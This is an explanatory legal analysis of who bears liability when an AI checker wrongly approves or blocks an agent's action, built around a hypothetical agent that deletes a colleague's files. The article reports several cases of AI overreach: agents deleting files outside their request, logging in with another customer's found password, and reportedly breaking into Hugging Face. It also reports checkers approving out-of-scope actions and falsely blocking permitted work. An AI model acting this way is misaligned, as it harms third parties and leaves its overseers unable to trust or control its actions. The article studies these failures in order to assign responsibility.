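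A general statement that a language model compared the action with the request would probably not be enough, because the court asked for the principles applied to this person's data. If the employer had kept only the one-token verdict from a first-stage check, it might be able to say little more than that.

The colleague who lost files is in a weaker position, because the deletion was not a decision about them and neither right to an explanation is likely to cover it. They could still use the general right of access under Article 15 to request any of their personal data in the log, such as an entry naming them as a file's owner.

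### How American courts admit machine records

If the dispute reached a US federal court, the party relying on the log would need to overcome two common objections. One is that the log is not genuine. The other is that it is hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered to prove what it asserts. The Federal Rules of Evidence provide several ways to answer these objections.

| Rule | What it allows | Use in the office case |
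|---|---|---|
| 803(6) | A routine business record can prove what it states, despite the hearsay rule | Notes that staff entered about the deletion |
| 901(b)(9) | A party can authenticate a record by describing the process behind it and showing that its results are accurate | An engineer testifies about how the software records verdicts |
| 902(13) | A qualified person can authenticate an electronic system's output in a written certificate | The engineer signs a certificate, and the other side gets notice and a chance to challenge it |

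Rule 803(6) requires that someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information, at about the time of the event, and that making such records was the business's regular practice. The opponent can still keep the record out by showing that its source or the circumstances make it untrustworthy. If the employer asked the checker to write an explanation after the colleague complained, the employer would struggle to present that explanation as routine.

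The checker's verdict may not be hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that a map pin Google Earth had placed automatically from a set of coordinates was not hearsay, because no person had made the statement. It also held that the rules on authentication cover concerns about a machine's errors. On that reasoning, the word "allow" in the log would need authentication but no hearsay exception.

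Authenticating evidence can be demanding when it requires showing accuracy. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, examines 19 federal opinions on that rule from January 2020 to April 2026. Courts found the evidence admissible, or potentially so, in twelve. The party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in only two, and most of the opinions also discussed testimony from a witness with knowledge.

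Two of the failures concerned certificates. One court refused to treat data on a UPS truck's movements as self-authenticating because the certifications did not address the system's accuracy. Another refused to admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages as a category because the government's certificate did nothing to establish where the information came from or whether it was reliable. An employer's certificate should therefore explain how the software records a verdict and why that process is accurate. Parties can use a matching hash to authenticate a copy under Rule 902(14), but the hash proves only that the copy matches the original.

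Even a valid certificate establishes only that the record is authentic. The colleague could still raise other objections, and a jury that saw the log could still disbelieve it.

### The proposed rule on AI evidence

None of these rules was written for a model whose output resembles an expert's opinion. Rule 702 requires an expert's testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, but a party who offers a model's conclusion without an expert might avoid that test. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same test to the model's conclusion.

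In May 2025, the judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 to publish a draft rule on AI evidence, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis. Others feared that it would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. The law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this," in a comment quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

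The committee rewrote the draft in May 2026. The new version covers AI specifically and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Other proof would suffice only in exceptional circumstances. The committee decided to consult experts in the autumn and then publish the text again for comment. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned a small conference for the consultation. The *Texas Law Review* essay notes that the rule can't take effect before December 2029. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) suggests that the wait may show whether the problem is big enough to need a rule.

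The draft's definition of AI includes machines that make decisions, so it would cover an AI checker. But whether Rule 707 applied would depend largely on what a party wanted to prove. If the employer offered the log to show that the checker allowed the deletion at 14:03, the log would be evidence of an event, and the rule would probably not apply. If the employer offered the verdict to show that the employee's request covered the colleague's files, it would be using the checker much like an expert, and would probably need a witness who understood the checker well enough to defend its reliability. For a closed product, that might mean someone from the vendor.

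### What happened when courts trusted Horizon

In 1999, the British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. It recorded sales and cash at branches run by subpostmasters, who were self-employed and had to cover certain losses. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often treated the shortfall as proof that the subpostmaster had taken the money or kept false accounts. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data.

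Lee Castleton ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington. Horizon showed a shortfall of about £26,000, and he repeatedly asked the Post Office's helpline for assistance. The Post Office sued him for the money. He represented himself in the High Court, which ruled in 2007 that he had to disprove the accounts because he had signed them. The judge concluded that Horizon had been working properly. Castleton lost and became liable for costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him.

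In 2019, after a group of subpostmasters sued, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could remotely insert transactions into branch accounts, in some cases making them look like the subpostmaster's own. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021. In most of those cases, the prosecution had depended on Horizon's figures, without independent evidence that any money was missing, and the Post Office had failed to investigate or disclose the system's problems. In 2024, Parliament passed a law quashing most of the remaining convictions.

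English law made such figures hard to challenge. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a prosecutor who relied on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed the requirement after the Law Commission advised that it was impractical. Courts went back to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. The subpostmasters could see the shortfall on their screens, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error reports that might have explained it.

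In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases, with responses due by April. One difficulty is deciding which evidence a new rule should cover, since requiring proof about every text message and digital photograph could slow down ordinary trials. The call for evidence did not itself change the law, and a change limited to criminal cases would not help a civil defendant like Castleton, whom the Post Office sued.

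A presumption of this kind suits an AI checker poorly. "Working properly" makes sense for a till that should add up correctly, but a checker can run as its maker intended and still approve 54% of out-of-scope actions, as Claude Code's did in Yang and colleagues' tests. If the employer argued that the employee was to blame because the checker had found the deletion authorised, a court would need to know the checker's miss rate on similar requests, since proof that the software had not crashed would be almost no use.

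### NIST's questions about agents

Fujitsu could act under a subpostmaster's name, which is a failure of non-repudiation. Non-repudiation stops people from credibly denying actions they took and protects them from blame for actions they did not take. The same problem arises if an agent works through the employee's account and the file server records every deletion as the employee's.

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. On auditing and non-repudiation, the centre asked how agents can log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable way, and how organisations can tie each action to a human authorization. It proposed to demonstrate answers with existing standards and commercial products, and took comments until 2 April. The paper sets out questions for a possible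 project and imposes no requirements.

If each agent had a separate identity, the server's log in the office case would distinguish the agent's deletions from the employee's. Linking the agent's deletions back to a human is harder, because neither a signature on the employee's request nor a log of the agent's stated intent would establish whose files the request covered.

### When the vendor holds the records

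The employer's log may contain the checker's verdict, but the vendor may have the only copy of what the checker read. The vendor may delete that copy before the colleague complains. The AI Act would not help, because the checker in the office case is not high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, the employer has to keep only the logs it controls.

A fatal crash in Florida in 2019 shows how much a dispute can depend on the vendor's records. A Tesla using the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a parked car and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby. *The Washington Post* reported in 2025 that the car had sent data about the crash to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the data. A specialist they hired recovered it from the car's computer, and Tesla then found the copy on its servers. The company denied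 hiding anything. The plaintiffs could recover the data because they had the car, but an employer using a hosted checker has no such machine to examine.

A court can order a company to stop deleting records, as a judge in New York did in May 2025 in the copyright suits against OpenAI. The order covered chat outputs that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to remove. OpenAI's duty to keep new outputs ended that September. Such an order cannot recover records that were deleted before it was made, and it can conflict with the privacy of people outside the dispute.

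Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party to a US federal case loses records it should have preserved. If that party did not take reasonable steps to keep them, the other side cannot get the information elsewhere, and the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge may tell a jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of them. An employer that forgot to export the checker's inputs before the vendor's routine deletion would probably escape that presumption, and the colleague would have to argue the case without those inputs.

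## When is the organisation or person relying on the checker liable?

Suppose the records survive and show that the checker approved the deletion. The employer might argue that the software made the mistake and nobody at the company did anything wrong. A court then has to decide whose act the approval was and whether that person or company broke a legal duty.

### Whose act was the approval?

Air Canada tried a similar defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could still claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its reply linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian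 dollars and applied within that period, but the airline refused the refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline was responsible for the chatbot's answers to customers. Moffatt received $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

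The same reasoning would make an employer responsible for what its AI checker allows, but this is an argument by analogy. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer, whereas the colleague never saw the checker's verdict. The *Moffatt* decision also has little authority. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Sookman (2024), in a commentary also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

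The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute adopted by every US state except New York, sets the rule for contracts made by software. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed their actions. The official comment treats such a program as a tool and holds whoever uses it generally responsible for the results. If an employer's agent orders 40 software licences and the AI checker approves, the employer can't avoid the contract just because no person saw the order. Section 14 does not cover harm outside a contract, such as the loss of the colleague's files.

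The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It attributes an automated system's action by the procedure the parties agreed on. If they agreed on none, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Under the model law, if a buyer's agent offers $20,000 for a $20 cable, the seller can't rely on the offer when the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew or should have known that. The model law has legal force only in countries that enact it.

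California's AB 316 applies to harm more generally. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. In California, then, the employer could not defend itself by saying that the checker acted on its own, but the colleague would still have to prove the rest of the claim.

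None of these laws needs to treat the AI system as a legal person, because each assigns liability to the people and companies behind it. American agency law takes the same approach. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) quotes its principle that "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Making the checker a legal person would not help the colleague unless the checker also had money or insurance, and doing so could give the employer somebody else to blame.

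A state of mind is harder to attribute than an act. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to swap currencies at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, arguing that the other side must have known they rested on a mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority looked at what the programmer knew and believed when writing the program, because the program was deterministic and did only what the programmer had set it to do.

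That approach would suit a policy engine, but nobody wrote the AI checker's interpretation of "stale files". A court that examined what a programmer knew would find nothing about the colleague. The majority's reasoning depended on the program being deterministic, so even a Singapore court would have to extend it to cover an AI checker.

### Was anyone careless?

Even if the approval counts as the employer's act, the employer isn't automatically liable for the lost files. A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and a loss that the breach caused. Rivers applied these requirements to Air Canada and found that it had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate and had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another.

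Most files in an office belong to the employer, so if the colleague is an ordinary employee, the employer bears most of the loss and the colleague has little to sue for. But suppose the colleague is a self-employed contractor who stores their own test results in the shared folder and has to repeat several weeks of work unpaid. A court would probably find that the employer owed the contractor a duty of care, because it gave the contractor the folder and let agents delete from it.

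The contractor could try to prove a breach by pointing to the employee's vague request or to the checker's mistake. An employer is generally liable for an employee's negligence in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful. That rule doesn't extend easily to the checker's mistake, because courts have no established way to find software negligent. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that the law should hold the people and companies using AI programs to objective standards of conduct, because the programs have no intentions. A court would not have to follow this proposal.

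The other way to hold the employer liable is to blame its own choices. The employer let the employee's account delete anything in the folder, kept no backup, and let an AI checker approve permanent deletions. If the employer was using Claude Code, the manual warned against relying on auto mode in place of review for sensitive operations. The contractor could use that warning to show that the harm was foreseeable.

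Causation depends on which lapse the contractor blames. If the contractor blames the vague request, they could cite Yang and colleagues' finding that stating the scope prevented most misses, which suggests that a clearer request would probably have saved the files. If the contractor blames the lack of a human reviewer, the employer could reply that a person would have approved the deletion too, since people in Yan's and Anthropic's tests often approved overreach or dangerous commands.

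The employer could not fully defend itself by showing that reviewers are often careless, because a court would ask what a reasonably careful reviewer would have done. But even a careful reviewer might have approved the deletion if the prompt left out the owners' names. The contractor would have a stronger argument about the missing backup, since a backup would have preserved the files no matter who approved the deletion.

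The contractor must also show a loss that the law of negligence covers. Common-law courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss, and they have disagreed about whether deleting data damages property. A court might also reduce the award if the contractor should have kept their own copies. A contract between the two could settle some of these points in advance.

### Which precautions were worth their cost?

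In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard, the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A party is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L).

Suppose one in every 200 deletions that the employer's agents propose would destroy someone else's files, and each loss costs $20,000. If the checker misses 54% of these harmful deletions, as Claude Code's did on the original requests in Yang and colleagues' tests, the chance that a proposed deletion causes a loss is 0.005 × 0.54, or 0.27%, and the expected loss is $54 per proposed deletion. Few precautions remove all of the risk, so the employer should compare the cost of each one with the loss it would prevent.

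| Precaution | Cost per deletion | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer who catches 60% of the harmful deletions the checker allows | $5.00 | $32.40 |
| A tired reviewer who catches 13.6% of them | $5.00 | $7.34 |
| A 30-day holding folder that cuts each loss to $100 | $0.10 | $53.73 |

On these numbers, all three precautions are worth their cost, but the holding folder is by far the best value. Once the employer has one, the remaining expected loss is 27 cents per deletion, so a $5 review is no longer worth paying for. The contractor's best argument may therefore be that the employer should not have let an agent delete files permanently.

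The prices, the one-in-200 rate and the sizes of the losses are invented, and the miss rates come from artificial tests. Judges also rarely do this arithmetic. They more often weigh the likelihood and seriousness of harm and the cost of avoiding it without using numbers. But an employer that never measured its checker's miss rate would struggle to explain why it considered the risk acceptable.

### Could an AI checker become the expected standard of care?

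Few companies used AI checkers before 2026, but an employer can't rely on common practice alone as a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm. Radio broadcasts had warned of the storm, but the tugs had no working receivers, which most tug owners did not supply at the time. Judge Learned Hand, writing for a US appeals court, held the tugs' owners liable anyway because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

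A claimant could make the same argument against a company whose staff let agents run without any permission checks. In Anthropic's planted-command test, the checker caught far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. If an agent wiped a client's disk in bypass mode, the company would have to explain why it had turned off a check that might well have stopped the command. However, this argument relies on an analogy with tugboats, and much of the support for it comes from Anthropic's study of its own product.

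The argument is weaker for actions that break unstated limits, because the checkers in the November study missed most of them. A company that relied on one of those checkers to protect other people's files could not cite the planted-command result in its defence. For actions that are both ambiguous and hard to undo, a court could reasonably expect a person to review the details, with enough information to understand them.

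A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court must first make a reasonable inquiry into it. In 2023, a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases ChatGPT had invented and for standing by the filing after others questioned it. Even if a second model had approved the citations, the lawyers would still have had a duty to check them.

A company could therefore be careless if it used no AI checker for routine work, or if it relied on an AI checker alone for high-stakes work. An expert witness would have to show how well each method performs on the kind of action that caused the harm.

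### Entering someone else's computer system

An agent may also act on systems that belong to outsiders. The main American law on this is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. The owner can also sue, but usually only if it has lost at least $5,000 within a year.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database he had permission to use, though not for that purpose. The US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that his improper purpose was not enough to show that he had exceeded authorized access, a ruling every American court must follow. According to SCOTUSblog's summary, a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, such as particular files,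 folders or databases.

In the office case, the employee's account could open the whole shared folder, so under *Van Buren* the agent probably did not exceed authorized access by reaching the colleague's files. Permission to enter is not a complete defence, because the CFAA separately forbids intentionally damaging data without authorization. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT administrator who deleted more than 600 of his employer's files before he quit, although deleting files was part of his job. Unlike Thomas, the employee in the office case intended no damage.

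#### Whose access was it?

A user's permission may not be enough to authorize access to a system that someone else owns. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), users had given a rival service their Facebook login details. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that Facebook could still revoke the service's access. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the service broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter.

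Amazon relied on that case against the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorized to use the store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a district court temporarily barred the assistant from the site.

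The Ninth Circuit reversed that order on 4 August. When a user asks for a product, the assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon, so the court concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help and that Perplexity probably does not. The court wrote that the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

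At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung had suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers itself, according to a report on Stockopedia. The court rejected that reading partly because the CFAA is a criminal law and courts resolve its ambiguities in the defendant's favour. Amazon's interpretation could have exposed ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity break in.

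Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against AI agents' "rogue actions and unintended consequences" (quoted in MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so the August ruling stands.

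District courts in the Ninth Circuit must follow the ruling's interpretation of "access", but the appeals court was only assessing, on an early record, Amazon's chances of winning. It left open whether a company with more control over its agent might itself be accessing the site. It also said it was not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability in other contexts, "including tort claims" (as quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

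Wu thinks the software's design is a poor basis for a lasting rule, because agents increasingly run on their makers' servers. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, uses its own virtual computer. Wu would instead ask whose task the agent was carrying out. If it was the user's, the agent would be presumed to share the user's right of access, unless the site's owner showed that the agent's maker had used the visit for its own purposes, such as a separate commercial project. Courts have not adopted this test.

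#### Can a checker's approval authorize the entry?

None of these cases involved an AI checker, so we have to work out its role by analogy. In the Amazon case, the assistant's user is the one who accesses the site, and the legal question is whether Amazon has authorized that user. A checker's verdict on what the user wanted can't count as permission from Amazon.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to collect old invoices from a supplier's website. The agent finds another customer's password in a file, uses it to log in, and downloads that customer's invoices too. The checker approves this because the request mentioned invoices. The access is still unauthorized, because the supplier never allowed the employee's company into that account.

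The approval could still be evidence of what the employee knew. The CFAA requires intentional access, and an employee who never saw the command and had no reason to expect it could argue that they did not intend a break-in. An earlier warning from the supplier would make that argument much harder. Under Wu's test, the checker's verdict might also help to show that the agent was trying to do the user's task and not its maker's, though a mistaken verdict would be poor proof of either.

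In English law, under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control that kind of access and lacks the consent of someone who is. The person commits an offence only if they also know the access is unauthorised. In a 1999 case about an American Express employee, the House of Lords held that permission to view some customer accounts did not extend to other accounts of the same kind. Neither a British employee's wish to see a supplier's records nor a checker's approval would amount to the supplier's consent.

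#### Contracts and trespass

A deployer that defeats a claim under the anti-hacking law (the CFAA) can still be liable for breaking a site's terms of service. The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon could continue to regulate access through its terms. Ropes & Gray gives the example of hiQ, which collected public data from LinkedIn. hiQ won an appeal on the CFAA in 2022, but a lower court then found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against it.

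On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies more on contract law, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the previous evening. Muse's users saw a message saying that access by an unauthorized AI agent violated the conditions they had agreed to.

That message was addressed to customers, who may face more legal risk now that a court has identified the user as the one accessing the site. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could sue Perplexity's users. According to Wu, Amazon's terms let it close the accounts of customers who break those terms by using agents, but the court record contains no sign that it has closed the account of any of the assistant's users. An employer whose agents visit other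 companies' sites should therefore treat each site's terms as limits on what its checker may approve.

### When the checker wrongly says no

A false block by an AI checker can also harm people, for example by stopping an agent from reopening a customer's account, paying a supplier on time, or sending a job application to the recruiter. The people affected have fewer legal options than someone whose files were destroyed, because their loss is usually financial and negligence law seldom covers financial loss. A supplier can claim under its contract for a late payment, whatever the reason, but a job applicant has no contract with the employer yet.

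Discrimination law can protect job applicants. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he had applied. Mobley sued Workday, although the employers were hiring.

Workday asked the federal district court in San Francisco to dismiss the case, arguing that it was not an employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts for another. According to the complaint, employers had handed Workday a traditional part of hiring, deciding which applicants to reject and which to advance. Lin thought that treating software decision-makers differently from human ones could "gut anti-discrimination laws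 in the modern era". She dismissed a separate claim that Workday was an employment agency.

In May 2025, Lin preliminarily allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling established that Workday had discriminated against anyone. Both rulings came from a trial court, so judges elsewhere may disagree with the agency theory.

Lin distinguished Workday's alleged role from that of ordinary office software, such as a spreadsheet or an email program, which takes no part in choosing candidates. A vendor whose checker decides which applications a hiring agent may forward looks more like Workday as Mobley describes it. A general-purpose checker that blocks one application is closer to the spreadsheet, because nobody assigned it a role in hiring. Both comparisons are analogies. Even if the vendor is liable, the employer remains responsible for its own hiring.

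An applicant may not need to prove that anyone meant to discriminate, because American law also restricts practices that disadvantage a protected group without adequate justification. Suppose a checker lets through 90% of qualified men's applications and 66% of qualified women's, so that the women's rate is 73% of the men's. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 80% generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The employer would then have to show that the practice was job-related and necessary for the business.

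The applicants would need the checker's record of blocks to calculate those percentages, because each sees only their own rejection. Most companies also have more reason to investigate a harmful approval, which leaves visible damage, than a block that loses them one candidate among hundreds. In Europe, an applicant may be able to demand human intervention under the rules on automated decisions, but only after learning that a machine made the decision.

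## When do producers pay, and how do contracts and insurance move the loss?

The self-employed contractor who lost several weeks of test results may be unable to prove that the employer was careless. The contractor could also sue the company that made the checker. Under product liability law, a producer pays for harm that a defective product causes, even if the producer was careful. But this law covers injuries and household property much better than work files, so contracts and insurance largely determine who bears the loss in the office case.

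### The EU's new product liability rules

The main EU law is the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It replaces a 1985 directive whose definition of a product had become uncertain as technology changed. The new definition includes software, so an AI system counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's machine or the provider's servers, and its developer counts as the manufacturer. Member states have to write the rules into national law.

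The rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*. Coding agents with AI checkers were on sale before then. A software update can make an old product count as new, but only if the change is substantial. Unless product safety law sets another threshold, a substantial update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create a hazard, or change or increase an existing one. If a vendor gives its checker a new model in 2027, the two sides could easily disagree about whether the rules apply.

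Claimants have to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that anyone was at fault. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the producer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. The producer may also have to compile a new document. If it fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

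For an AI checker, disclosure could include the instructions in force that day, the producer's internal test results and the input the checker read. An employer's own log is unlikely to contain all of these. But the disclosure order covers only evidence the producer still has.

Even with those documents, a claimant may be unable to show how a model's calculations led to the word "allow". If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes the defect or the link, and the producer can try to rebut that. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and claimants don't have to explain how the AI system works to qualify for this lower standard of proof.

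A producer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defence. A company that has published its checker's miss rate would struggle to use this defence. The producer also remains liable for defects it introduces through its own updates.

An employer can also be a manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. An employer that builds its own checker from a downloadable model might therefore face an individual's claim as the checker's producer.

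### Which losses fall outside

The directive compensates only natural persons, meaning individual human beings, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company's files | No | The company is not a natural person |
| A self-employed contractor's test results | No | The contractor used the data for work |
| A spreadsheet used for both work and household accounts | No | Any professional use excludes data |
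| A laptop used for both work and home | Yes | Only exclusively professional use excludes physical property |
| A relative's family photos | Yes | The data was private |
| A job that an applicant lost because of a false block | No | Purely financial loss and discrimination are not enough on their own |

The office case therefore probably falls outside the directive, whoever owned the files. An employee's work files belong to the employer, and the contractor's test results are professional data. According to the preamble, the European Parliament and Council excluded such data to avoid too many lawsuits. The contractor could still sue the producer under national rules on negligence or contract, but without the directive's presumptions.

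Even a covered claim may be small. If an agent tidying a home computer deletes a relative's photos, the relative can claim the cost of recovering them, but may have no material loss if a free backup exists. If the photos cannot be recovered, compensation for distress depends on national law.

### When is a checker that is known to err defective?

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, the court must consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. An AI checker arguably has such a purpose, so in a case the directive covered, the contractor's lawyer would cite the approval itself as evidence of a defect.

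The producer would argue that no checker catches everything and that it had disclosed this, as Anthropic did by publishing miss rates and a warning about sensitive work. Such disclosures affect what the public can expect, but according to the preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Reasonably foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as when a machine operator loses concentration. A vendor that sells a checker because people stop reading prompts could hardly argue that it didn't foresee inattention.

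The harder problem is that the public has no settled expectation about miss rates. A judge who compared Anthropic's checker with a typical person might find it safe enough, because it stopped far more of the planted dangerous commands than the human testers did. If the judge instead asked whether people expect a permission check to protect a colleague's files, the checkers' results in Yang and colleagues' November tests would look much worse.

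Many American courts instead ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential 1998 summary of American law, uses this test for design defects. A judge can apply this test using measurements. For example, according to Anthropic's March figures, the checker with only its quick first stage would have missed 6.6% of overeager actions instead of 17%, but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions instead of 0.4%.

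Suppose again that 50 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The stricter design would prevent about five misses and add about 806 false blocks, or roughly 155 for each miss prevented. If a false block costs 50 cents of someone's time, preventing a miss costs about $78. That is worth paying if the average miss destroys $20,000 of work, but not if it causes a minor nuisance. If only five of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, the cost rises to about $775.

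These calculations combine real error rates with invented prices and an invented number of dangerous actions, and they leave out how users react. Anthropic could argue that people interrupted that often would turn the checker off, as many had already done with permission prompts. The contractor would do better to propose moving files to a holding folder instead of deleting them permanently. That would protect the files whatever the checker decides, though the vendor would answer that the employer could have set up such a folder itself.

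In an American court, a competitor's safer checker is good evidence that a better design was feasible. Under the EU directive, however, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

American law also recognises manufacturing defects, in which one unit departs from its intended design, such as a bottle with a cracked neck. The producer is liable for these defects no matter how careful it was. Claude Code's default rules block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, so a claimant could argue that approving such a deletion departed from the design. On this theory, nearly every miss would be a defect, and the published miss rate would be a defect rate. The producer would reply that the software ran as built and that any design based on a language model will make occasional errors. No court appears to have decided this question for an AI checker.

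American claimants also face two earlier obstacles. Courts disagree about whether software is a product, although in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the design of the Character.AI chatbot go ahead. And US product liability generally does not cover purely financial loss.

### The withdrawn directive and the October debate

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to help people sue over AI under national rules on fault. It would have let judges order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. Companies could also have sued under it, which they cannot do under the Product Liability Directive. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

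On 22 October 2026, the European Parliament argued over whether to bring back the withdrawn AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI with an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay. She wants a liability act that also covers testing and development.

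Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which have yet to take effect, and needs less regulation. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had also called the AI Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). In that interview, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, said several members of the Parliament saw a gap when AI companies' experiments harm outsiders.

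The law does leave a gap, at least in compensation. The AI Act lets regulators demand information and impose fines, but it doesn't provide compensation for victims. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, so the directive may not cover a model that escapes during a laboratory's own tests. Even if it did, a company whose systems were damaged couldn't claim under it. It is less clear whether a new law is the best remedy, because the company could still sue for negligence, and nobody has yet shown how such a claim would fare.

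In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The framework would cover a few advanced developers and a severe kind of harm. It would not help the contractor, because an agent that deletes the wrong folder at its own user's request is not carrying out a cyberattack.

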